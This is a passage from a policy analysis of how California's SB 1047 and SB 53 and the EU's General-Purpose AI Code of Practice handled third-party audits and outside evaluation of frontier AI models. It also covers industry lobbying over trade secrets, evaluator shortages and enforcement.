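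This was possible but not very likely. Calvin described the agency's rules as a way to make audits independent and effective, and a rule about which weapons test to run would have stretched that purpose. Anthropic expected the arrangement to work without unnecessary enforcement. It thought a good version could produce clear standards and a healthy market for audits, but a bad one might distract auditors from safety.

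In the same letter, Anthropic named third-party auditors as one way to make regulation adaptable in a fast-moving field. It complained that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans, and said more transparency would have "very few downsides".

The company didn't argue in either letter that an auditor would expose its secrets, and in August it didn't object to the Attorney General's new right to see unredacted protocols and audit reports. Calvin presented the audit as a check on secrecy, since an auditor who saw the full documents could tell whether a company was redacting too much.

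In July, Anthropic objected to enforcement before harm had occurred and to a new state agency. By August, it also criticised the audit clause, but only because the clause might bring back pre-harm enforcement.

### OpenAI and the federal government

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom, about the same version of the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models because the models affected national security and American competitiveness. He asked for no amendments and did not mention audits, access for outsiders or trade secrets.

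Kwon's argument was mostly about expertise. The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which he said federal agencies understand far better than California does. He wrote that if states hired from the same small pool of specialists, every agency would be weaker. He added that a single federal framework would help the United States compete with China, and that state rules would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He did not object to states regulating deepfakes and bias in hiring.

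Wiener replied the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He said that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and that OpenAI had already committed to the kind of safety testing the bill required.

He was nearly right about the letter. Kwon did name the safety protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, but objected only to a state being in charge of them. Kwon didn't say any of the duties were unworkable or too expensive.

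But Wiener's further inference, that OpenAI apparently accepted the bill's core provisions as reasonable, doesn't follow. Someone who thinks California shouldn't regulate frontier models has no need to address each provision. For the same reason, we can't infer from OpenAI's silence about the audit whether it would have objected to one.

The argument about expertise is strongest where officials would have to judge the threat themselves, for example by deciding whether a model's answers would help someone build a biological weapon. SB 1047 left most of that work to the developers and their private auditors. Anthropic pointed out that California could also use guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. Kwon's worry about scarce specialists had some basis, because the August amendments had expanded the board from five members to nine to add experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety,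 but this required only a handful of people.

The bigger weakness in OpenAI's case was that there was no federal law to defer to. Companies had promised to test their models, but no law required them to, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. Kwon cited three bills in Congress. He described one as backing the AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to research resources, and the third as supporting AI education. He didn't claim that any of them would make a developer write a safety protocol or let someone check it. He also relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Republican Party had promised in July to repeal.

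Wiener said that he too would prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. Anthropic also told Newsom that Congress probably wouldn't act in time. Wiener cited as a precedent California's data privacy law, which the state had passed while Congress did nothing. That is a good answer to the general claim that states should wait, but a less complete one on national security, which privacy law mostly doesn't address. On national security, he cited endorsements from retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and former assistant secretary of defense Andrew Weber.

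### Musk

Musk, who owned the frontier developer xAI, supported SB 1047, which included a mandatory annual audit. His support is weak evidence of xAI's view of the audit itself. Fortune also reported that Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm, the Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill.

### The veto

The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, another release from Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

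Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous or more so. He warned that regulating the wrong systems could give the public "a false sense of security".

Cost and computing power are crude measures of danger. But if small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to cover them as well, or to regulate models by what they can do. Newsom gave no evidence that the public would become complacent. Covering smaller models might also have subjected start-ups to the law, which the investors fighting the bill feared.

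Newsom also criticised the bill for applying strict rules to large models whether people used them in high-risk settings or for basic tasks. This criticism makes more sense for harms like an unfair loan decision, which depend on where a company uses the system, than for the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed. A model that a shop uses to answer customers' questions may still be able to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and a thief who stole its weights could use it for that.

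Newsom's last main criticism was that the bill was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Ways of reducing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", he wrote, and regulation had to keep pace. Anthropic had said much the same in its August letter but concluded that the law should use adaptable tools such as third-party auditors. An annual audit against a company's own protocol adapts fairly easily, because the auditor checks the company against that year's version. SB 1047's audit was less flexible, because it also covered the duties written into the bill.

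Newsom's veto message doesn't mention audits, trade secrets or confidentiality. It also doesn't mention liability or open source, which much of the lobbying was about. He may still have had these issues in mind, because a veto message gives the reasons a governor wants to defend in public. He opened with California's share of the world's leading AI companies, a figure that CalChamber's consultants had also used.

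In his veto message, Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument. He disagreed with "those who say" that California had no role in regulating the national security risks of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress didn't act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment observed that he did not deny that SB 1047 was a serious attempt to govern the most powerful models.

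Newsom promised to work with the legislature on a replacement. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe, enforceable consequences. He did not say who should check whether a company was following its protocol.

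## The EU Code of Practice: outside evaluation and the trade secret objection

While California looked for a replacement for SB 1047, experts in Europe were drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which outsiders would test the most capable models. Of the four texts, only the Code took effect with an outside check still in it. Developers objected that the check went beyond the law it was supposed to implement, and Google added that outside assessors could expose a company's secrets. These arguments had hardly come up in the debate over SB 1047.

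### A voluntary code for binding duties

The EU's AI Act is binding law and came into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills.

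The Act mostly leaves open how a company should do all this. The Code supplies the detail while other bodies write technical standards (Torchio and Goodger, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, 2025). The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers of general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for those whose models pose a systemic risk.

Companies choose whether to sign the Code. Tamarack has the same legal duties either way, but if it signs, it can point to the Code to show that it is complying with the Act. Otherwise, it must persuade officials that its own methods are adequate. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that signing creates no legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

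Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, and held workshops with developers. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that big technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

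### From the first draft to Appendix 3.5

The first draft, in November 2024, called for independent experts to assess systemic-risk models where appropriate, and left much of the detail open. The second followed on 19 December. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that passages they hadn't revised might still change, because they might not have got to them yet. Companies that disliked outside assessment therefore had good reason to keep lobbying.

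The third draft, from March 2025, would have required developers to get an outside risk assessment before releasing a model, unless the model counted as safe enough. It would also have required them to help outsiders examine the model after release. The chairs dropped the performance indicators, which Google had attacked a month earlier, but kept the outside assessment.

That draft also had critics who wanted stricter rules. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* (Küsters), the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, complained that the role of external evaluations was still unclear. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected to which risks developers had to consider, not to who assessed them. They said that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version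 of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI Act negotiators*.

The final Code, published on 10 July, sets out the rule on outside evaluation in Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter. Technology's Legal Edge reports that there had been talk of removing the requirement, but that the final text makes outside evaluation mandatory "in most circumstances" for signatories with systemic-risk models.

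The final version requires outsiders only to evaluate the model, whereas the March draft called for a broader assessment of its systemic risks that included model tests. Appendix 3.5 doesn't require a third-party audit, so the evaluator doesn't have to check whether Tamarack kept the promises in its protocol.

### The two exceptions

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company starts by choosing a reference model, which must normally have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The company must also know that model well, so it will usually choose one of its own.

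The company then compares the two models. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm, and its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher. Nothing the company knows about the new model's design, abilities or safeguards can point to a greater risk. The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might need outside tests for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

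If Tamarack releases a smaller, cheaper version of last year's model, it can probably skip the outside evaluation. It would still need one, at least for biological risk, if the new model were much better at planning laboratory work. This distinction is sensible, but Tamarack compares the models itself, and a quick benchmark could miss a dangerous ability that a skilled outsider would have found.

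The second exception is for a company that can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must start looking early, for example by publishing a call that stays open for 20 working days. Candidates need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. If the search fails, the company can go ahead without an outside evaluator, but it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

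Twenty working days is four weeks, the search period Soder and Oueslati had proposed in March. The exception addresses much of the complaint that evaluators were scarce, because a shortage alone cannot block a release. But a company could abuse the exception by offering a fee or timetable that no serious evaluator would accept and then reporting that its search had failed. It would be up to the EU's AI Office to detect this.

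### What the companies told the German government

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, runs a public register of lobbyists in which companies file the papers they send to ministries and legislators. Some of the papers don't name an author, but the register shows who filed them.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* is Google's two-page paper on the second draft. Google's German subsidiary sent it to the Finance Ministry on 17 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Google wrote that mandatory third-party risk assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach and would create bottlenecks. It also described them as "potentially exposing sensitive IP" (intellectual property), but did not explain how the exposure would happen.

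Google then added that "independent testing should be preferred", which is puzzling in an argument against outside assessment. It may have meant that outsiders should test a model but not review the company's whole risk assessment. If so, the final Code moved closer to Google's position.

The second half of the paper gives far more space to secrecy, and Google discussed the Code's disclosure rules there under their own heading. It objected to giving exact parameter counts, describing its training infrastructure and energy use, publishing frequent reports, and disclosing details of data licences. Google warned that the infrastructure details would create security vulnerabilities. Its other objections were mainly about commercial secrets and the burden of reporting, and none of the objections involved an outside evaluator.

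The register lists six Google papers on the Code, one of them 102 pages long, so the two-page summary is better evidence of what Google chose to stress to a finance ministry than of the company's full position.

Microsoft made a more detailed argument in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which its German subsidiary sent to the Economics Ministry on 8 April 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external assessment without requiring it. It argued that the Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, that the science was young, that few outsiders were qualified, and that there was not yet a good way to tell whether an outsider's tests were valid.

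Microsoft raised trade secrets only about the form on which developers document their models. It didn't want to describe how a model's architecture departed from the standard one, give the number of data points to two significant figures, or explain in detail how it made synthetic training data. Elsewhere in the paper, it objected to the draft's emphasis on "white-box" and "grey-box" access, which lets an evaluator see all or some of a model's internal workings. It didn't cite trade secrets there, though the argument would have fit naturally. It asked for flexibility and suggested that outsiders could contribute to the company's own tests or report flaws for a reward.

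Meta's German subsidiary filed several papers, which Lobbyregister (2026) reproduces. In May 2025, Meta asked for a pause of at least two years in the AI Act and said that fixing the Code would not be enough. In September, it complained that the Act would "force disclosure of trade secrets", without naming a rule. In October, it told the European Commission in a 31-page submission that documentation could reveal a model's architecture and optimisation techniques, and that the template for summarising training data required commercially sensitive information.

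| Company and date | Version in print | Objection to outside evaluators | Subject of the secrecy complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Second draft | IP, bottlenecks, conflict with the Act's risk-based approach | Outside assessors, in one clause; documentation and training data, under a separate heading |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | Third draft | Should be optional; few assessors; immature science | Documentation form |
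| Meta, May 2025 | Third draft | None | None |
| Meta, October 2025 | Final Code | None specific to outsiders; says standards for evaluation don't exist | Documentation and the summary of training data |

Most of the copyright complaints in these papers were not about secrecy. Google objected to unworkable opt-outs for copyright holders, to liability and to rules that would reach beyond Europe. Microsoft wanted to limit the technical signals a website could use to refuse data collection. Copyright overlapped with secrecy only where a company had to disclose what data it had used or how it had obtained it. On this point, the final form calls only for categories of data sources, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

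German trade associations focused on cost. In *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the industry federation BDI attacked the third draft's reporting and compliance burdens. The digital association Bitkom (2025), whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed the final Code as simpler than the early drafts but called its testing duties too broad and vague.

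### Does the Code exceed the Act?

Both Google and Microsoft argued that the Code required more than the Act did, and Microsoft made the argument better. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but doesn't require outsiders to do it. Recital 114, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, refers to internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". In 2023, the European Parliament wanted the Act to mention independent experts as one way of evaluating a model, but the final articles left that out. A developer could reasonably feel that the Code was taking away a choice that the final Act had left to it.

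Microsoft was right about what the Act requires, but that doesn't prevent a voluntary code from going further. The Code is meant to turn general duties into specific ones, which signatories accept in exchange for knowing what the regulator expects. "As appropriate" also implies that external testing is sometimes the appropriate kind, so someone has to specify when it is.

The best answer to this is that the Code is less voluntary than it looks, because a company that refuses to sign has to justify its own approach to a regulator that already prefers the Code's. That puts pressure on companies to sign, but it falls well short of a legal requirement.

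Google's claim that mandatory assessment contradicts the Act's risk-based approach is harder to defend. The requirement applied only to models in the Act's highest category for general-purpose AI, and the final text exempts those that add no risk over an earlier model. It is hard to see how the rule could be more risk-based without letting developers decide whether their models need outside assessment.

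Microsoft proposed something close to that. It said the Code should encourage external assessment when three conditions held: the model posed risks that existing models didn't, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified outsiders. The first and third conditions closely match the two exceptions in the final Code, so the disagreement was about the second. A company the size of Microsoft can nearly always claim enough expertise, so under its proposal it would almost never have needed an outsider.

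### The trade secret argument at its strongest

None of these companies developed the trade secret argument against outside evaluators, but a better case is available than the one Google made.

Evaluators who test a model before release see it when information about it is most valuable. They learn that it exists, what it does well and roughly when it will launch, and a rival that knew this could release its own model sooner. If they also have access to the model's internal workings, they may be able to infer something about its design or training, and they can take that knowledge with them without copying any files.

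The shortage of evaluators makes the IP problem worse, because competing developers will probably have to share evaluators and may also try to hire the evaluators' staff. Google listed the two problems separately.

A confidentiality agreement helps only if the evaluator can pay for breaking it. Suppose Tamarack has a training technique worth €500 million and its evaluator is a non-profit with €10 million. If the technique leaks, Tamarack can recover at most 2 percent of its loss, and no court can make the technique secret again. SB 1047's supporters could hardly dismiss this point, since commenters found the same weakness in Anthropic's plan to deter developers through liability. A mandate also makes it harder for a company to reject an evaluator it doesn't trust.

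The trade secret objection is serious when applied to deep access but much weaker when applied to ordinary testing, because most of what ordinary tests reveal about a model's abilities will be public soon after launch. Evaluators can often do deeper work on the developer's own machines without holding the weights, and they rarely need to see the training data or code, which contain many of the most valuable secrets. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic also let government institutes in the United States and Britain test models before release, which shows that pre-release testing can be compatible with keeping secrets. They did so voluntarily, though, which fits the argument that developers mind compulsion more than exposure.

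### The replies

To protect confidentiality, Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to accredit and supervise evaluators, so that developers could share sensitive details with people they had reason to trust. Accreditation would deal with careless evaluators and those with conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't give a small non-profit the money to cover the damage from a leak.

Soder and Oueslati's proposal for more government testing is a better answer to the strongest form of the trade secret objection, because a public institute doesn't sell its services to a developer's rivals and a state can afford to pay damages. They pointed to France's new AI security institute and its British counterpart as models. They also wanted grants and competitions to bring in more private evaluators, which would make it easier for rival developers to use different ones.

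They also cited precedents. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo outside scrutiny every year, despite the sensitivity of their technology. This comparison is strong because Google, Meta and Microsoft all run such platforms and already have to admit auditors. But it supports a compliance audit like SB 1047's more directly than it supports testing a model before release. Their comparison with boilers and syringes is weaker, because an inspector learns little about a boiler that a competitor couldn't learn by buying one.

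Soder and Oueslati wanted outside evaluators mainly because they thought a developer shouldn't evaluate itself. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as examples of what happens when profit interferes with safety checks. Enron and Wirecard fit this argument poorly, because both had outside auditors who approved false accounts. Those cases show the danger of auditors who depend on their clients, which supports the supervision that Soder and Oueslati proposed. Boeing is a better example, because its own employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

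The point about self-grading does answer Microsoft's second condition, because even a developer with the best experts in the world may have a reason not to look too hard for problems in its own model. Smaller companies that build products on that model often have to accept it on the developer's terms and can't easily check it themselves. Soder and Oueslati argued that independent results would help these companies, and that mandatory testing could therefore encourage innovation. This benefit is a reason to accept some risk to trade secrets, but it doesn't reduce that risk.

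Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups, also supported outside evaluation. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, it welcomed the final requirement, saying that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise and make the results more credible. It asked for more detailed guidance. It also worried about what developers might do to evaluators, and asked for stronger "safe harbor" rules, which protect evaluators from legal action over honest testing. It did not discuss trade secrets, though developers worry about what evaluators might do with their information.

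### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral agreed to sign the Code in July 2025, and OpenAI soon used it in its lobbying over SB 53. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* confirms Microsoft's signature. Microsoft had asked unsuccessfully for external assessment to be optional, but the requirement evidently didn't stop it from signing.

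Google announced on 30 July that it would adhere to the code, with reservations. According to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that he was still concerned that departures from copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. In the published remark, he did not identify those requirements. Judging by Google's February paper, he was probably thinking mostly of documentation and training data. Outside evaluation may have been among the "steps that slow approvals", but that is a guess.

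xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. The chapter it accepted is the one that contains the external evaluation requirement, and the two it rejected are about documentation and copyright. Whatever xAI thought about secrecy, it was willing to promise outside testing.

Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He did not single out evaluators or trade secrets. In its lobbying papers, Meta wanted the EU to pause the Act and, by October, to delete the whole chapter on general-purpose models, so rewriting Appendix 3.5 would almost certainly not have persuaded it to sign.

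Refusing to sign the Code also did little to protect Meta's trade secrets. The Act itself requires every developer it covers to provide the documentation and training data summary that Meta said would expose those secrets. Meta had less reason than most developers to fear letting an evaluator see a model's weights, because it had published the weights of its Llama models.

### Enforcement in 2026

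The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, without the pause Meta had sought, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would work with signatories that hadn't yet put every commitment into practice instead of treating them as having broken the Code.

That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began under the Act's timetable. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that wrongly skipped an outside evaluation could still argue that it had met its legal duty to evaluate the model in some other way. But it would have to explain why it hadn't used the method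 it had promised to use.

Meta was still lobbying in February 2026, when its entry in the Lobbyregister listed a revision of the Code among its aims. By not signing the Code, Meta avoided promising to bring in outside evaluators. But even when a company hasn't signed, the Act lets the Commission evaluate its model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code.

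## SB 53: an audit requirement added in July 2025 and removed in August

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that outsiders help assess the risks of frontier models. A month later, an Assembly committee added an annual audit to Wiener's new bill, SB 53. A second committee removed it six weeks later. Technology trade groups opposed SB 53 before the audit was added and after it was removed, but the legislature's analyses quote none of them about the audit. They argued against outside auditors in a dispute over another bill, AB 1405.

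### What the governor's experts recommended

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) published its final report on 17 June. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had opposed SB 1047. The group did not endorse any bill and described its approach as "trust but verify".

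The group favored outside assessment because transparency is limited to what a company knows, and it thought developers alone could not fully understand the risks of such a new technology. It saw three advantages in outside assessors. Thousands of people are willing to look for dangers in a model, far more than any company employs. Their backgrounds are more varied, so they notice different problems, and they have no commercial ties to the developer.

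The group expected developers to benefit too. If an outsider had verified a company's precautions, the company could show that it followed good practice, which might reduce its liability. Its rivals would then have a reason to match it.

Most of this supports external evaluation in general better than the compliance audit in SB 53. A thousand volunteers may find a danger that Tamarack's staff missed, but they can't read Tamarack's board minutes. The group also distinguished true third parties from contractors hired by a developer, and SB 53's auditors would have worked under contract to the companies they audited.

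### The clause of 16 July

Wiener had based much of the 8 July version of SB 53 on the report, but left out mandatory outside checks. Developers only had to disclose what outside assessors did, including how much access they had before release and whether the company restricted what they could reveal. A developer that used no assessors would have had little to disclose.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the audit requirement at its hearing on 16 July, with Wiener's agreement. Its staff wrote that a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quoted the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that companies would define and publish their own protocols, "and then they will have to follow them."

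From 1 January 2030, every large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its safety protocol, and listed any serious lapses over the previous year and any passages in the protocol too unclear to check. The audit team would have needed an expert in corporate compliance and a technical expert in model safety. Homewood and colleagues had suggested a similar pairing.

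The developer would have had to show the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law, plus any other material "reasonably necessary" for the audit. At Tamarack, that would surely have included the weapons test report and the access logs. The company might have argued that some staff emails weren't necessary, and the clause provided no quick way to settle such a dispute.

The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days, and the developer would have kept the full report for five years. SB 1047 would have made more information public by requiring developers to publish a redacted audit report.

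The penalties were modest. A developer that knowingly skipped its audit, without creating a serious danger, could have been fined up to $100,000. The bill then covered only companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, so the fine would have been less than 0.1 percent of a developer's annual revenue. A thorough audit might well have cost more than the fine. An auditor who broke the rules, for example by knowingly misleading the Attorney General, could have been fined up to $10,000.

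Two of the objections to SB 1047's audit would have had little force against SB 53's. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that AI safety had no standard measures to audit against, but SB 53's auditor would have checked whether the company kept its own promises. Anthropic had worried that state officials would dictate developers' precautions by writing rules for auditors. SB 53 gave no agency the power to write such rules.

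### What the July letters were about

Like the CalChamber coalition, which wrote on 12 July, Chamber of Progress was responding to a version without an audit.

Parts of the Chamber of Progress letter don't match even the 8 July version. The group criticised a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but the bill then defined large developers only by the number of operations used in training. It also objected to the phrase "materially likely", which did not appear in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The Assembly's analysis of the 2 September text reprinted the letter unchanged, after the audit requirement had been added and removed. Readers of that analysis could easily have thought the group was objecting to the latest version.

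The coalition mainly objected to the bill's use of a developer's size as a guide to danger. It said this would cover safe models from large companies and miss dangerous ones from small companies. In support, it could quote Newsom's veto message and the working group, which had said that training computation worked best as a first filter and had cautioned against thresholds based on company size.

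This was a fair criticism, but a capability threshold also has problems. If the law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, Tamarack would have to test a model for those capabilities to find out whether it was covered, and a start-up would have to run the same tests to prove that it was exempt. With a computing threshold, both companies know before training begins whether the law applies to them. The working group itself said that computation might still be the most attractive of the cost-based measures. The coalition suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks for capabilities, but those benchmarks didn't exist yet, so nobody could have complied with them.

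The coalition's complaint about vague definitions was stronger. The bill's list of dangerous capabilities included "assist in a cyberattack", which plenty of ordinary software can do. The coalition wanted the bill to use the working group's idea of marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older tools such as search engines already pose. It acknowledged that the bill limited the problem by counting a capability only if it could contribute to a catastrophe.

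The bill also required developers to describe their tests and safeguards "in specific detail". The coalition feared that a company would have to keep a published safeguard even after finding a better one. But the bill let companies change their protocols if they published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The coalition's comparison with a bank that posts the locations of its security cameras online had a similar weakness, because companies could black out details in their published plans to protect their cybersecurity.

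Chamber of Progress answered that even the redactions would reveal information, because the bill required a company to describe what kind of information it had removed and why. If Tamarack wrote that it had removed a method for halving its training costs, its rivals would learn that such a method existed. This is a good point, but the bill required an explanation only as far as the reasons for secrecy allowed, so Tamarack could have written only "trade secret concerning training".

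### August, while the audit was in the bill

SB 53 included the audit requirement from mid-July until 29 August. A 20 August analysis for the Assembly Appropriations Committee describes the requirement and lists CalChamber, Chamber of Progress and TechNet among the bill's opponents, but doesn't give their reasons.

The most important company document from these weeks is OpenAI's letter to Newsom. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, sent it on 11 August. He asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, both of which OpenAI had already done.

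Lehane's proposal would have exempted OpenAI from all of SB 53, including the audit requirement, though he didn't name the bill or mention audits. He argued that state rules should not duplicate or contradict federal and international ones, and that inconsistent rules would help Chinese competitors. He also said that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because some tests require sensitive information and expertise in national security.

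Lehane was probably right about testing, because a federal specialist with access to classified information is better placed than a private auditor to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But SB 53's auditor would have checked whether OpenAI had followed its own protocol, rather than testing its models, and that check doesn't require a security clearance.

Lehane's two substitutes also differed greatly. The EU Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, and European officials can enforce the law behind it. OpenAI's agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation was voluntary, and the company could leave it. Under Lehane's proposal, an agreement of that kind would have been enough on its own.

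Lehane did not cite trade secrets, and even recommended government tests that would involve sensitive information. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubted that OpenAI wanted harmonised rules, since it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected it simply wanted fewer bills.

Lehane also urged the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily afford. The CalChamber coalition had complained in July that SB 53 left smaller developers out, so a legislator could not have satisfied both.

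Meta and the investors spent money on politics instead of publishing arguments about the clause. Transformer reported that Meta had launched a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) to discourage AI regulation in California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. Google took no public position on SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

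Transformer reported that opponents of SB 53, mostly in private meetings at Wiener's office, said the bill would create needless paperwork, reveal trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. This is the best evidence that secrecy mattered to opponents while the audit requirement was in the bill. But the report is second-hand, and it doesn't name the companies that made the trade-secret argument or connect it to auditors. The argument is at least as likely to have been about the bill's publication rules as about the audit.

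### Were there enough auditors?

The most developed argument against mandatory audits in California in 2025 was that the auditing profession wasn't ready. People commenting on the working group's draft had raised it in March, describing third-party evaluation as immature and short of standards, and saying that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. Developers were partly responsible for the access problem, since they decide who gets access.

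The argument then became central to the debate over AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill to create a public register of AI auditors. The bill would have applied when another state law required an independent audit of an AI system. No such law existed yet, and the bill did not create one. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), auditors would have had to enrol with the Government Operations Agency from 2027 and publish their procedures. The bill would have barred them from having a financial interest in a client beyond their fee and from taking a job with a client within a year of auditing it.

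BSA opposed the register. It told the committee that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. It said it was concerned by any legislation creating auditing regimes for private companies' AI systems, and preferred impact assessments, which companies usually carry out themselves.

CalChamber agreed that the bill was "premature", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a Senate hearing. CalChamber's witness said that a register without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust.

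CalChamber had a point, because being on an official list can make an unqualified auditor look respectable. BSA's position is harder to defend, because it complained that auditors had no framework for professional conduct while opposing a bill that would have started to create one. Its preference for impact assessments suggests that it objected to mandatory third-party audits themselves, not only to their timing.

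BSA was also thinking mainly of a different kind of audit. Its example was AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions about things like access to jobs or services. An auditor of hiring software has to decide what counts as unfair and how to measure it, so a lack of standards is a serious problem. Standards matter less when an auditor is checking whether a named executive signed a test report, although she would still need technical knowledge to judge whether the company ran the test it had promised.

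Supporters of AB 1405 expected demand for audits to create a supply of auditors. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wrote that people enter new markets to fill gaps, and that it made sense for the state to help. TechEquity Action argued that a young field needed structure to grow.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the same reasoning to defend the audit in SB 53. It accepted that the auditing market was undeveloped, but argued that governments should encourage markets that serve the public when economic forces alone don't support them. It said a 2030 start date would give auditors a "four-year runway".

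The delay answers much of the objection, because accountants and testing firms could have hired and trained staff knowing that customers would come. A possible shortage of customers is a harder problem. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies covered by the final law's main duties: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Five audits a year would not support many specialist firms, and an auditor that depended on one of the five companies might hesitate to give it a bad report. Work in Europe and voluntary reviews could have added customers. The committee didn't discuss whether the market would be large enough.

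In the objections to AB 1405 that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, TechNet and its allies said the bill's protections for whistleblowers at auditing firms duplicated existing law. The quoted objections don't mention confidentiality, though the bill gave opponents grounds to raise it. It generally barred auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information, but let them share it with another enrolled auditor when they needed professional advice, and that auditor might have been working for a competitor of the client.

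### How the audit came out

The Assembly Appropriations Committee reviews bills that cost the state money and, twice a year, decides in private which of them will go forward. Its *Preliminary Results* (2025) for 29 August show that SB 53 could proceed "as amended to strike the third-party audit requirement" and to raise the revenue threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million. The bill's 2 September text made both changes, and more amendments followed on 5 September.

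The committee didn't give a reason. Cost to the state is unlikely to have been the reason, because developers would have paid the auditors. In its 20 August analysis, the committee estimated the Department of Justice's costs at about $2 million a year for incident reports, investigations, enforcement and other work, and listed no separate cost for audits.

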